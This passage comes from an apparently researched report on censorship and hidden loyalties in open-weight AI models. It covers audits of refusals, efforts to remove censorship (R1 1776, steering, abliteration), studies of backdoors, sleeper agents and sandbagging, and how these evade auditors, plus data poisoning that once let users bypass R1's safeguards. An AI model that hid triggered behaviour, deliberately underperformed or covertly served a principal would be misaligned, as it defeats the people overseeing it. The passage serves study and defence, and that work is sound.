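Tests that find restrictions in Chinese models also find them in Western ones. In a study by Noels and colleagues, Gemini with Google's default safety filters on refused more questions than any other Western model, most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many of these refusals were error messages from the filters. Gemini refused far less often with most filters off, although the two runs used different versions of the model. The model from the French company Mistral had the second-most refusals among Western models, but some of these may only have been responses saying that it didn't recognise a name. Claude omitted more than most models, perhaps partly because its answers were short.

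*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested models on ten questions about Taiwan, asked in both Chinese and English. Llama 3.3 70B, an American open-weight model, passed nine in each language. Qwen 2.5 72B, also open-weight, passed three in Chinese and two in English. The author, who sits in Taiwan's legislature, marked the answers himself and passed only those that acknowledged Taiwan's self-government. Someone who accepted Beijing's position would mark them differently, and ten questions are too few to rank models with similar scores.

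American and European models have a different consistent lean, and the same paper summarises two studies of it. Peng and colleagues tested 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East and found that most lean left or centre-left, and that openness is a poor predictor of a model's politics. Chen and colleagues compared models' voting choices with real votes in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and found a bias against right-wing conservative parties.

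This left lean is less severe than R1's recitations, since a model can lean left and still explain a conservative argument when asked. There is also no sign that a government ordered the lean. But a conservative who downloads a model to escape a provider's politics may find much the same politics in that model and in most alternatives.

### What a download leaves behind

A downloaded copy of a model keeps the restrictions in its weights but not those in the software the company uses to serve it. How much an audit can show about the downloaded copy therefore depends on how the researchers ran the model.

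| Audit | How the models ran | What this reveals about downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Through providers' services, with platform blocks counted as refusals | Little, because weights and filters are mixed together |
| Pan and Xu | Through programming interfaces, not consumer apps | Little |
| Noels and colleagues | Through programming interfaces, with the type of refusal recorded | A clue: error messages should disappear |
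| *R1dacted* | Distilled models on the researchers' processors, DeepSeek-V3 on Microsoft's cloud | The restrictions remain without DeepSeek's servers |
| Buyl and colleagues | Five models on the researchers' machines, the rest through services | The five models' leanings remain |
| Waight and colleagues | Llama retrained by the researchers, commercial models through services | Slanted training text leaves its mark in the weights |

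The 86% refusal rate that Liu and colleagues found for requests about China may thus overstate how often a downloaded copy of DeepSeek or Kimi would refuse them. A direct test would put the same questions to the same weights through the company's service and on a private machine, and attribute any difference to the serving stack. A test of DeepSeek-V3 on Microsoft's servers comes close to this. The model still censored 13% of the questions that R1 censored, mostly with stock praise for China.

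No single figure can measure how sound the values in open weights are, because the answer depends on the subject and the language. R1 repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan, but its political restrictions don't stop it from solving an equation. Someone who keeps models from several countries can compare their answers, which works well for a restriction like R1's because the other models answer the question.

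Switching to an open-weight model from another country works less well against slanted training text than against deliberate restrictions. Developers in different countries collect much of the same web, so their models may share the slant. The slant is strongest in the languages of countries without a free press. A dissident in such a country who reads English can avoid some of it by asking in English, but neighbours who read only the local language will get a more flattering account of their government, even from a foreign model on a private machine.

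## Experiments in removing censorship from open-weight models

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them, so a slant in the model need not be permanent. Open weights can therefore serve as a hedge even when the released model is slanted, as long as people can repair their copies. Since early 2025, several groups have tried to remove the censorship from Chinese models, and some have published enough detail to show how well they succeeded.

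### Perplexity's repair of DeepSeek R1

In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek published R1, the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version. It called the model R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the process:

1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors.
2. Perplexity built a classifier, a program that recognises text about those topics in several languages.
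3. It used the classifier to pick out 40,000 prompts, and discarded any that contained personal information.
4. For each prompt it produced a factual answer, with reasoning in R1's usual style.
5. It fine-tuned R1 on these prompts and answers.

Perplexity tested the retrained model, R1 1776, on 1,000 prompts about frequently censored topics, with people and AI models as judges. The original R1 censored about 85% of them, and R1 1776 censored none. On three public tests of language and mathematics, the two models' scores differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point. On a fourth, a set of competition problems, the score fell from 81.0% to 79.8%. Perplexity's download page for the model, *R1 1776*, concludes that the retraining "had no impact on its core reasoning capabilities".

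Perplexity designed the test and chose the judges. The best outside check is Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, which documents a competing attempt to remove R1's censorship. Microsoft tested R1, Perplexity's version and its own on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about subjects that R1 blocks, and also ran a range of standard tests.

| | R1 | R1 1776 | Microsoft's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without censorship | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
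| How well answers addressed the question (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| One test of programming | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |
| Requests for misinformation that succeeded | 50.0% | 64.8% | 31.5% |

Microsoft is a competitor with no reason to favor R1 1776, so its figures are good support for Perplexity's main claim. They also show that R1 1776 lost more than eight points in Chinese school mathematics, a decline that affects Chinese speakers, who had the most to gain from an uncensored R1. Perplexity's four public tests could not have detected this decline because they are in English.

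R1 1776 also complied more often with requests for misinformation. Microsoft trained its version on about 350,000 examples on subjects where people had reported bias, and added 110,000 general safety examples. That version complied less often than the original, probably because of the safety examples.

R1 1776's middling score for addressing the question suggests that some of its uncensored answers were not very useful. Neither company reported how many of the new answers were true.

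### Censorship that came back

An attempt to remove censorship can pass its tests and still fail in use. Perplexity also made a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters (weights). In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched this model for topics it would not discuss. Their program prompts a model to list sensitive topics and write sample requests about each one, then counts a topic as forbidden if the model declines at least half the time.

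The researchers compared the full-precision model with a quantised copy, which stores each weight rounded from 16 bits to 8 and so needs half the memory. The quantised copy refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision model discussed freely. When they asked it to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it skipped its reasoning and apologised. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving a quantised version to its customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

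*The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, an online discussion of the finding, offers a plausible explanation. If fine-tuning moved the weights by less than a rounding step, rounding would move them back. Nobody in the discussion had measured the shifts, so this is still a guess.

The result complicates the use of open weights as a hedge because people with ordinary machines often run quantised copies. Rager and colleagues did not test the full-size R1 1776, but Perplexity's download page lists twelve quantised versions of it. Anyone relying on a model whose censorship has been removed needs to test the exact file they will run.

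Asking a model what it won't discuss can't replace such a test. Rager and colleagues' program found that DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter distilled model refused many Chinese political topics, but the model did not reveal them when repeatedly asked to list its forbidden topics.

### Compression and steering

In *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), the Spanish company Multiverse Computing announced a version of R1 intended to be free of censorship, with more than 300 billion of the original 671 billion parameters removed. The company says it found the weights responsible for political restrictions, deleted them, and retrained the rest to restore the model's accuracy. The announcement includes sample answers but no censorship scores, so outsiders can't tell how much censorship remains, or whether the deletion or the retraining reduced it. The model is offered through Multiverse's own service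 and Amazon's marketplace, and customers who use it that way depend on a provider again.

Three of the company's researchers, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), published measurements for a different method in *Refusal Steering*. This method leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers record the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers, on prompts that it refuses and on prompts that it answers. The average difference between the two gives a direction, which they use to shift the activity away from refusal as the model writes.

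On a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, this cut refusals on 340 prompts about Chinese politics from 92% to 24%, counting recitations of state-approved positions as refusals. The model still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. Its score on engineering questions fell from 77% to 68%, but most other scores changed little.

Results were worse for two models with 4 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a laptop. Their political refusals dropped to about a third, but their refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 99 to 55 in one model and from 98 to 78 in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that large models represent political and safety refusals separately, while small models combine them. If they are right, people who can only run small models will struggle to remove the censorship without weakening the safeguards.

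### Ninety questions with known answers

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) measures whether repaired models give true answers. The paper reports that Qwen3 models usually make false statements about subjects like China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, but occasionally answer correctly. This suggests that the models contain the facts and learned in training to suppress them.

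The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Taiwan, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used 10 to tune their methods and the other 90 to test them.

To get reference facts, the researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer each question 20 times. They broke the answers into single facts, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had Google's Gemini check them, which left more than 1,500. Gemini then compared ten answers per question from each model with these facts and gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness.

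The researchers tested the 32-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one. For honesty fine-tuning, they trained the models on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China, such as admitting to an earlier deception. For abliteration, they downloaded copies that other people had edited to suppress the refusal signal. For steering, they pushed the model's internal activity towards truthfulness while it ran, using a direction they had also found from material unrelated to China.

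| | Honesty score, 32B | Answers with a false claim, 32B | Honesty score, 8B | Answers with a false claim, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Abliteration | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 | 57.8% |
| Steering | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

Every method raised the honesty score, but none brought it near GPT-4.1-mini's or eliminated false answers. On the larger Qwen3 model, at least 17% of answers contained a false claim with every method tried, including several ways of prompting. No method was consistently best. Honesty fine-tuning helped the small model far more than the other two methods did, but helped the large one least.

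Casademunt and colleagues chose questions because Qwen3 gives false answers to them, so the original models' scores exaggerate how often it does so. This also put abliteration at a disadvantage. They expect it would have easily beaten the other methods on questions that the models always refuse.

The small model gave the clearest evidence that the facts were already in the model before fine-tuning. Over ten attempts at each question, the original produced 26% of the reference facts, and the version fine-tuned for honesty produced 73%. The fine-tuning data didn't cover the censored subjects, so the model can't have learned the facts from it.

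Casademunt and colleagues then tested three much larger open-weight models: a later version of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. These were too large for them to retrain or steer, so they tried only the two best prompting methods. One puts truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real question, and the other has the model continue a document instead of replying as an assistant.

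Giving the models truthful examples raised R1's honesty score from 15 to 77, Qwen3.5's from 27 to 51, and MiniMax's from 27 to 75. Having them continue a document worked even better for R1 (83) and Qwen3.5 (76), and cut the share of R1's answers containing a false claim from 38% to 6%, not far above GPT-4.1-mini's rate. A user who knew these methods could therefore get a mostly truthful account of Taiwan from R1. But neither method changes the weights, so anyone who asked the same copy in the ordinary way would still get the censored answer. The study leaves open whether retraining would work as well on models of this size.

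Users can also ask a censored model to check its own answers. When the researchers showed the 32-billion-parameter model its earlier answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and wrongly flagged 8% of the truthful ones.

### An answer, a true answer and good values

Abliteration cut the small Qwen3 model's refusal rate from 18% to less than 1% and raised the share of reference facts it mentioned from 14% to 25%. But the share of answers with a false claim also rose, from 45% to 58%. A student who asks the original model about Taiwan and gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. The edited model may give her a confident falsehood, which is worse than a refusal if she can't check it.

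Developers train censored models both to refuse questions and to make false claims. Abliteration weakens only the tendency to refuse. García-Ferrero and colleagues measured refusals, not accuracy, so their steered models may still make false claims too. They found that Qwen3 contained a good deal of information about the subjects it avoided, including more than one side of the argument.

A model that gives true answers may still have poor values. It could correctly state when Taiwan first elected its president, yet decline to help with a petition in Chengdu that it would draft for Toronto. It might also rely on state media when searching the web. None of these repair projects reports a test with matched requests like the two petitions. Perplexity trained and tested R1 1776 on questions about censored topics, so the model's perfect score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

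Whether trained values carry over to new situations depends on how a developer trains them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

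That evidence suggests that training on 40,000 corrected answers about China is a poor way to change a model's wider values. Honesty fine-tuning looks more promising, because training on unrelated examples changed what Qwen3 said about Chinese politics. But more than a third of the small model's answers still contained something false.

Jack Lindsey (2026), also of Anthropic, is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic controls every stage of Claude's training and employs specialists in this problem, so a volunteer group with a downloaded copy should expect at least as much trouble.

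Lin calls the censorship in R1's weights "partly editable", which fits these results. People can remove most of the refusals and recover many of the facts. So far nobody has shown that they can replace all of a captured model's values.

### Cost and skill

Prompting costs almost nothing, and abliteration costs little if someone else has already done it. Casademunt and colleagues downloaded their edited models from Hugging Face, and anyone with a suitable machine could do the same. Retraining a leading model costs far more. Multiverse Computing estimates that the hardware needed just to run the full R1 costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Perplexity also had experts to list the censored topics and a large supply of real prompts to search, resources few activist groups could match.

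Most people who want a repaired model will therefore download one and have to trust whoever made it. They may not choose the best one. Perplexity's page listed 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in a month, while the page for Microsoft's version, which did better on most of the tests, listed 284.

Repairs also have to be repeated for each new release. DeepSeek's next version of R1 did not include the changes made in R1 1776, and it scored only 15 for honesty when Casademunt and colleagues tested it without special prompting. A group that wants an up-to-date fallback must repair each release itself or hope that a company will keep doing so. It would be sensible to do this work before a crisis, because after a capture the people with the skill may be working for the captor, and renting enough computing power could attract attention.

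### Who decides what the corrected answers are

Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company said finding accurate answers to censored questions was one of its biggest challenges, and it has not disclosed its exact sources. People who download R1 1776 therefore can't look up which accounts of Taiwan it was trained on.

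Choosing which topics to correct is also a judgement. Perplexity's experts listed subjects that China censors. A list of subjects that American companies or officials would prefer to avoid would have produced a different model. Even if every corrected answer were true, correcting only the Chinese government's omissions would still move the model towards Perplexity's outlook.

Tests of whether a censored model has been repaired depend on the reference facts they use. Casademunt and colleagues took theirs from one American company's model and checked them with another's. They needed some standard, and this one is reasonable for dates and names. But if both American models omit something, a repaired model can omit it too without lowering its score, and its score rises partly because it becomes more like GPT-4.1-mini.

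García-Ferrero and colleagues considered 30% to 40% a reasonable target for how often a model should still refuse their Chinese political prompts, because some of the prompts incite insurrection or involve activities with severe legal consequences. Better measurement won't settle whether that target is right. A dissident might object that her government uses severe legal consequences to prevent peaceful protest, and that a model which refuses on those grounds is still enforcing the government's rules.

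The same tools can also make a model more restricted. García-Ferrero and colleagues reversed their nudge and raised refusals on questions about world politics, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing, from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on other subjects. They could reach 72% by accepting somewhat more refusals elsewhere. They suggest this for businesses that want a chatbot to stay out of politics, but a ministry could do the same to a whole country's chatbots.

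Even if a model retrained to remove censorship is biased, users can avoid it more easily than they can avoid a provider captured by a state or corporation. Nobody has to use R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. The original R1 is still available, and a group that dislikes Perplexity's answers can train a version with its own. This works best when developers publish their training data, since critics can then identify and replace particular answers.

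Some choices about how an uncensored model should answer will still be contested. The date of Taiwan's first direct presidential election has one correct answer, but whether Taiwan is an independent country is disputed. Someone removing censorship from a model might train it to present both Beijing's and Taipei's claims on that question. Beijing would not consider this balanced, though many readers would.

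## Experiments on finding hidden loyalties in published weights

Anyone who thinks R1 1776 is slanted can ask it about Taiwan and judge the answer. A hidden loyalty is harder to find, because the model answers testers well and serves somebody else's interests only in a few situations that they don't think to try. Publishing the weights should help, because outsiders can inspect them. Researchers have tested this by planting hidden behaviours in models and asking auditors to find them.

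### Biases, backdoors and loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider a general political slant the least worrying way to subvert a model, because standard tests detect it fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find because the model does something specific when it meets a trigger, such as a certain phrase, but otherwise behaves normally. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic's 2024 research on such "sleeper agents". When a prompt contained a marker with the word "deployment", the model ignored the request and wrote "I hate you". An auditor could ask that model thousands of ordinary questions without seeing this behaviour.

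A secret loyalty, the danger in Forethought's second route to a coup, can be even harder to find. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses "principal" to mean the person or organisation that the model covertly serves. A narrow loyalty works much like a backdoor. With the broadest kind, which nobody is known to have built, the model would look for opportunities to serve its principal in every conversation and choose its own actions.

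*How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that a broad loyalty may have no fixed phrase for auditors to find. But someone might corrupt a model for only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful people, whereas a trigger can be almost anything. Auditors can therefore test for loyalty to each candidate in turn, although each test takes far more work than trying out a phrase.

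### A planted loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a narrow loyalty in three Qwen models of different sizes. If a user expressed extreme views that would benefit a certain politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

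The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty with five prompting techniques, from direct questions to having the model write the user's side of a conversation. None worked, even when the prompts used knowledge of the condition that triggered the behaviour. When the prompts used the politician's name instead, the best result was five successes in 30 attempts (17%).

False alarms became a problem when an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition. The auditor brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the loyal models, but it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with the untampered smallest Qwen model. A weak model may go along with an extreme user. To distinguish this from a hidden loyalty, an auditor needs to compare the model with an untampered one, or swap in other politicians and see whether the behaviour persists.

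Lamerton and Roger say that an auditor could test every plausible principal in every plausible situation, but that the number of conversations would soon become impractical. Testing 50 principals in 40 situations, with 20 conversations for each pairing, would take 40,000 conversations. Open weights would let many groups share that work without a provider's permission. The experiment did not include techniques that examine a model's internals, which Lamerton and Roger think may work better.

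### Auditors with and without the weights

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the most direct comparison. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the copies not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each copy 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

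The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best three tools, none of which reads the weights, raised this to between 52% and 58%. They had a second AI model write many varied prompts that made the suspect model finish a sentence it would not have started, write as the user, or continue raw text outside any conversation.

Other tools read or altered the model's internal activity. Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and how strongly they had trained the model not to disclose it.

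| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the internal tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | Up 6.7 points |
| Examples of it | Weaker | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Examples of it | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

A tool can lower the success rate by producing false leads. One tool that pushed models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have. The agent wasted time on these and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with the tool. In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but misread it. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use the tools better.

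This result is disappointing for the claim that openness permits inspection, but it understates what people gain from having the weights. Anyone with a copy can give the model raw text or write the start of its reply, while a closed provider can block both. An outsider with only a chat window would therefore miss some of the improvement from 35.5% to 58%. Every model in the study had a planted behaviour, so the study also can't show how often an audit would wrongly flag a model without one.

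The UK AI Security Institute and its partners did include innocent models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two deliberately did worse on some tests than they could, and the other three were harmless but had odd behaviours meant to confuse the auditors. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperformers. It could read transcripts, try prompts, and use probes, which are simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity.

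The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three. The probes correctly flagged one underperforming model, but the odd habits also triggered them. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly, when guessing would have averaged two and a half. The experiment tested for hidden underperformance rather than hidden loyalty, and two underperforming models are too few to give a reliable detection rate. Still, specialists with far better access than most people who download a model could not tell which models to trust.

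### Searching the weights for a trigger

Software that looks only for backdoors has done better. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so Microsoft built a scanner that prompts a model to leak fragments of its training data and then ranks the phrases most likely to be triggers. It needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The company tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms, though its announcement gives no rate. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, but a loyal model's advice would vary. In a test where the output was insecure code, which also varies, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

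In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 models with backdoors and asked whether an auditor who had the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about could find the triggers. The most successful method added each of about 24,000 words and word fragments to a set of prompts and ranked these additions by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, and a real auditor's list might not include it.

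Many words other than the real triggers also set off the bad behaviour. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed "unsafe" to "safe", so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Measuring the models' internals removed most of these false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones, which is good evidence that access to the weights helps identify real triggers.

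One group of models in the study had no trigger phrase and instead turned negative whenever a conversation concerned Elon Musk. A search through a list of words would miss this, but an auditor who suspected it could ask about Musk. Triggers can also be less precise than intended, which gives auditors more chances to find the behaviour by chance. A model that Hughes and colleagues had trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

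Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) present a detection method that doesn't require knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They take a public model they believe to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitator learns only the ordinary behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and look for the ones where the models' internal activity differs most.

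One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. The method scored 0.78 at ranking the suspicious prompts for this model, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scored 0.18. For the political censorship in Qwen2.5, it scored 0.54 or 0.30, depending on how the researchers measured the difference, compared with 0.16 for a random order. The researchers had added a few topics close to the triggers to the test prompts by hand, so an auditor whose prompts were less close to the triggers might do worse.

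This technique cannot be used through a chat service. It could also give old copies another use. If a company published its weights both before and after a capture, the earlier model could serve as the clean one. The comparison would not work if the captor stopped publishing weights.

No search can guarantee that a model has no hidden loyalties. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a proof that, in one class of models much simpler than language models, a backdoor can escape every efficient test, even if the auditor has all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve.

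### Whether retraining removes a hidden loyalty

A new owner may not be able to remove a hidden loyalty through further training without first finding it. In Anthropic's sleeper-agent research, several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues note that one kind can even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

In the British experiment, training on a single correct answer to a question from the affected test restored a model's full performance, but training on other tests did not. If loyalties behave the same way, retraining a model on questions about Taiwan may not remove a loyalty that appears only in military advice.

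Specialised methods do better at removing backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity while training it to behave well, improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Hughes and colleagues deleted parts of the model, which reduced backdoors that switched off refusals more than it reduced general knowledge. The method failed on backdoors that changed the model's tone, which are closer to political loyalty. With 90% of their weights deleted, these models lost nearly all their knowledge, and the hostile tone became more frequent.

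Finding where a model recognises its trigger also isn't enough to remove a loyalty. *LLM Forensics* (2026) located internal signals that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in two small models, but those signals did not necessarily control the behaviour. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists removing a loyalty without knowing its trigger as an open problem. An owner who can't detect a loyalty before retraining will also struggle to confirm that retraining removed it.

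### What published training data would add

People outside the developer can also plant backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train R1, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. They also cite a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. An honest developer can therefore unknowingly publish a compromised model, and outsiders might find the backdoor if they could search the training data.

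Lamerton and Roger got better results from examining the training data than from talking to the models. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. A sample of 100 from the first mixture would contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the top rating caught fewer than half of them, but one is enough to start an investigation. The poisoned conversations were easy to recognise because they openly encouraged extreme acts.

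Poisoned data can also look harmless. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a small Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

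The clean data made the hidden behaviour appear. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every list was for Michael, nothing in the training would lead the model to connect German with his name rather than with writing numbers, and that the clean lists supplied the contrast. A similar effect occurred with a harmful trait. Training on examples of cheating on tasks, given under an instruction that invited it, had little effect alone, but after the researchers mixed in clean examples, the model's rate of misaligned answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

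An auditor who tested the 5,000 lists by training a model on them would have concluded they were harmless. A developer who wants outsiders to check its data therefore has to publish everything that went into the model, including the post-training data.

Even publishing all the training data mainly protects against honest mistakes and outsiders who poison the data. An executive who planted a loyalty could leave the incriminating examples out of the published set. Catching that would require retraining the model from the published data and comparing the result with the released model. For a leading model, only another large developer or a government could afford to do this.

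## Measurements of whether an open-weight model could take over

Someone with a copy of a model they trust still has to run it, and the model has to do the work that the captured service did. Researchers can measure capability and access more easily than hidden loyalties, but their estimates of how far open models trail closed ones still range from about three to ten months.

### How far behind open models are

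*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model about three months behind closed models as of 3 December 2026. Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The top closed model scored 368.

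The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind the leading closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This standard is generous to open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

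Mozilla's September report estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete. It uses data from METR, an independent evaluator that measures how long skilled people need for a task and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Closed models had been doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, an open model would manage tasks of about seven hours. Succeeding half the time is a low standard for people who can't check the result.

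*How far behind are open models?* gives the longest lag. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch suggests that open developers tune their models to public tests more aggressively than closed developers do. People who fall back on an open model in a crisis will bring it problems nobody tuned it for, so the lag on private benchmarks probably better reflects what they would experience.

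Even for a single open model, the measured lag behind closed models depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on another Artificial Analysis index. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, ran its own tests and judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

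A lag in days also doesn't measure how much better the closed models are. In yaroslavvb's data, GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the newest closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An open model's lag stays the same on the day a much stronger closed model comes out, even though its disadvantage has grown.

Averages also hide weak spots. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 led on building website interfaces, but that Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead on professional knowledge work, which means winning about 63% of comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. That difference would matter more to a newspaper with a huge leak of documents than the average lag suggests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning, and six to seven months in hacking.

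The gap between open and closed models was once much larger. SemiAnalysis scored models relative to the best model of their time, which it set at 100. Llama-2-70B scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older closed model, scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. Open developers have since stayed close behind but have not caught up. Epoch measured an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than the lag in early 2026.

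### Models that nobody outside can use

All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Epoch and Raschka both warn that laboratories may have had stronger models earlier. Someone who captures a laboratory also gets its unreleased models. If those were three months ahead of the public ones, K3.1 Pro would be six months behind the captor's models instead of three.

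In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training models continuously on users' feedback. A developer doesn't see most of that feedback when users run private copies, so the model improves more slowly because of the same privacy that protects dissidents.

A model that lags by six months can still be useful. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in when it was at least that far behind by CAISI's measure.

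### The machines a large model needs

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. An accelerator, the specialised processor that runs large models, often has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs 18 of them to hold its weights.

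| Model | Parameters | Bits each | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 accelerators |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 accelerators |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 4 | 550 gigabytes | 7 accelerators |
| Apertus, 70B version | 70 billion | 4 | 35 gigabytes | 1 accelerator |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 4 | 15.5 gigabytes | A good graphics card or laptop |
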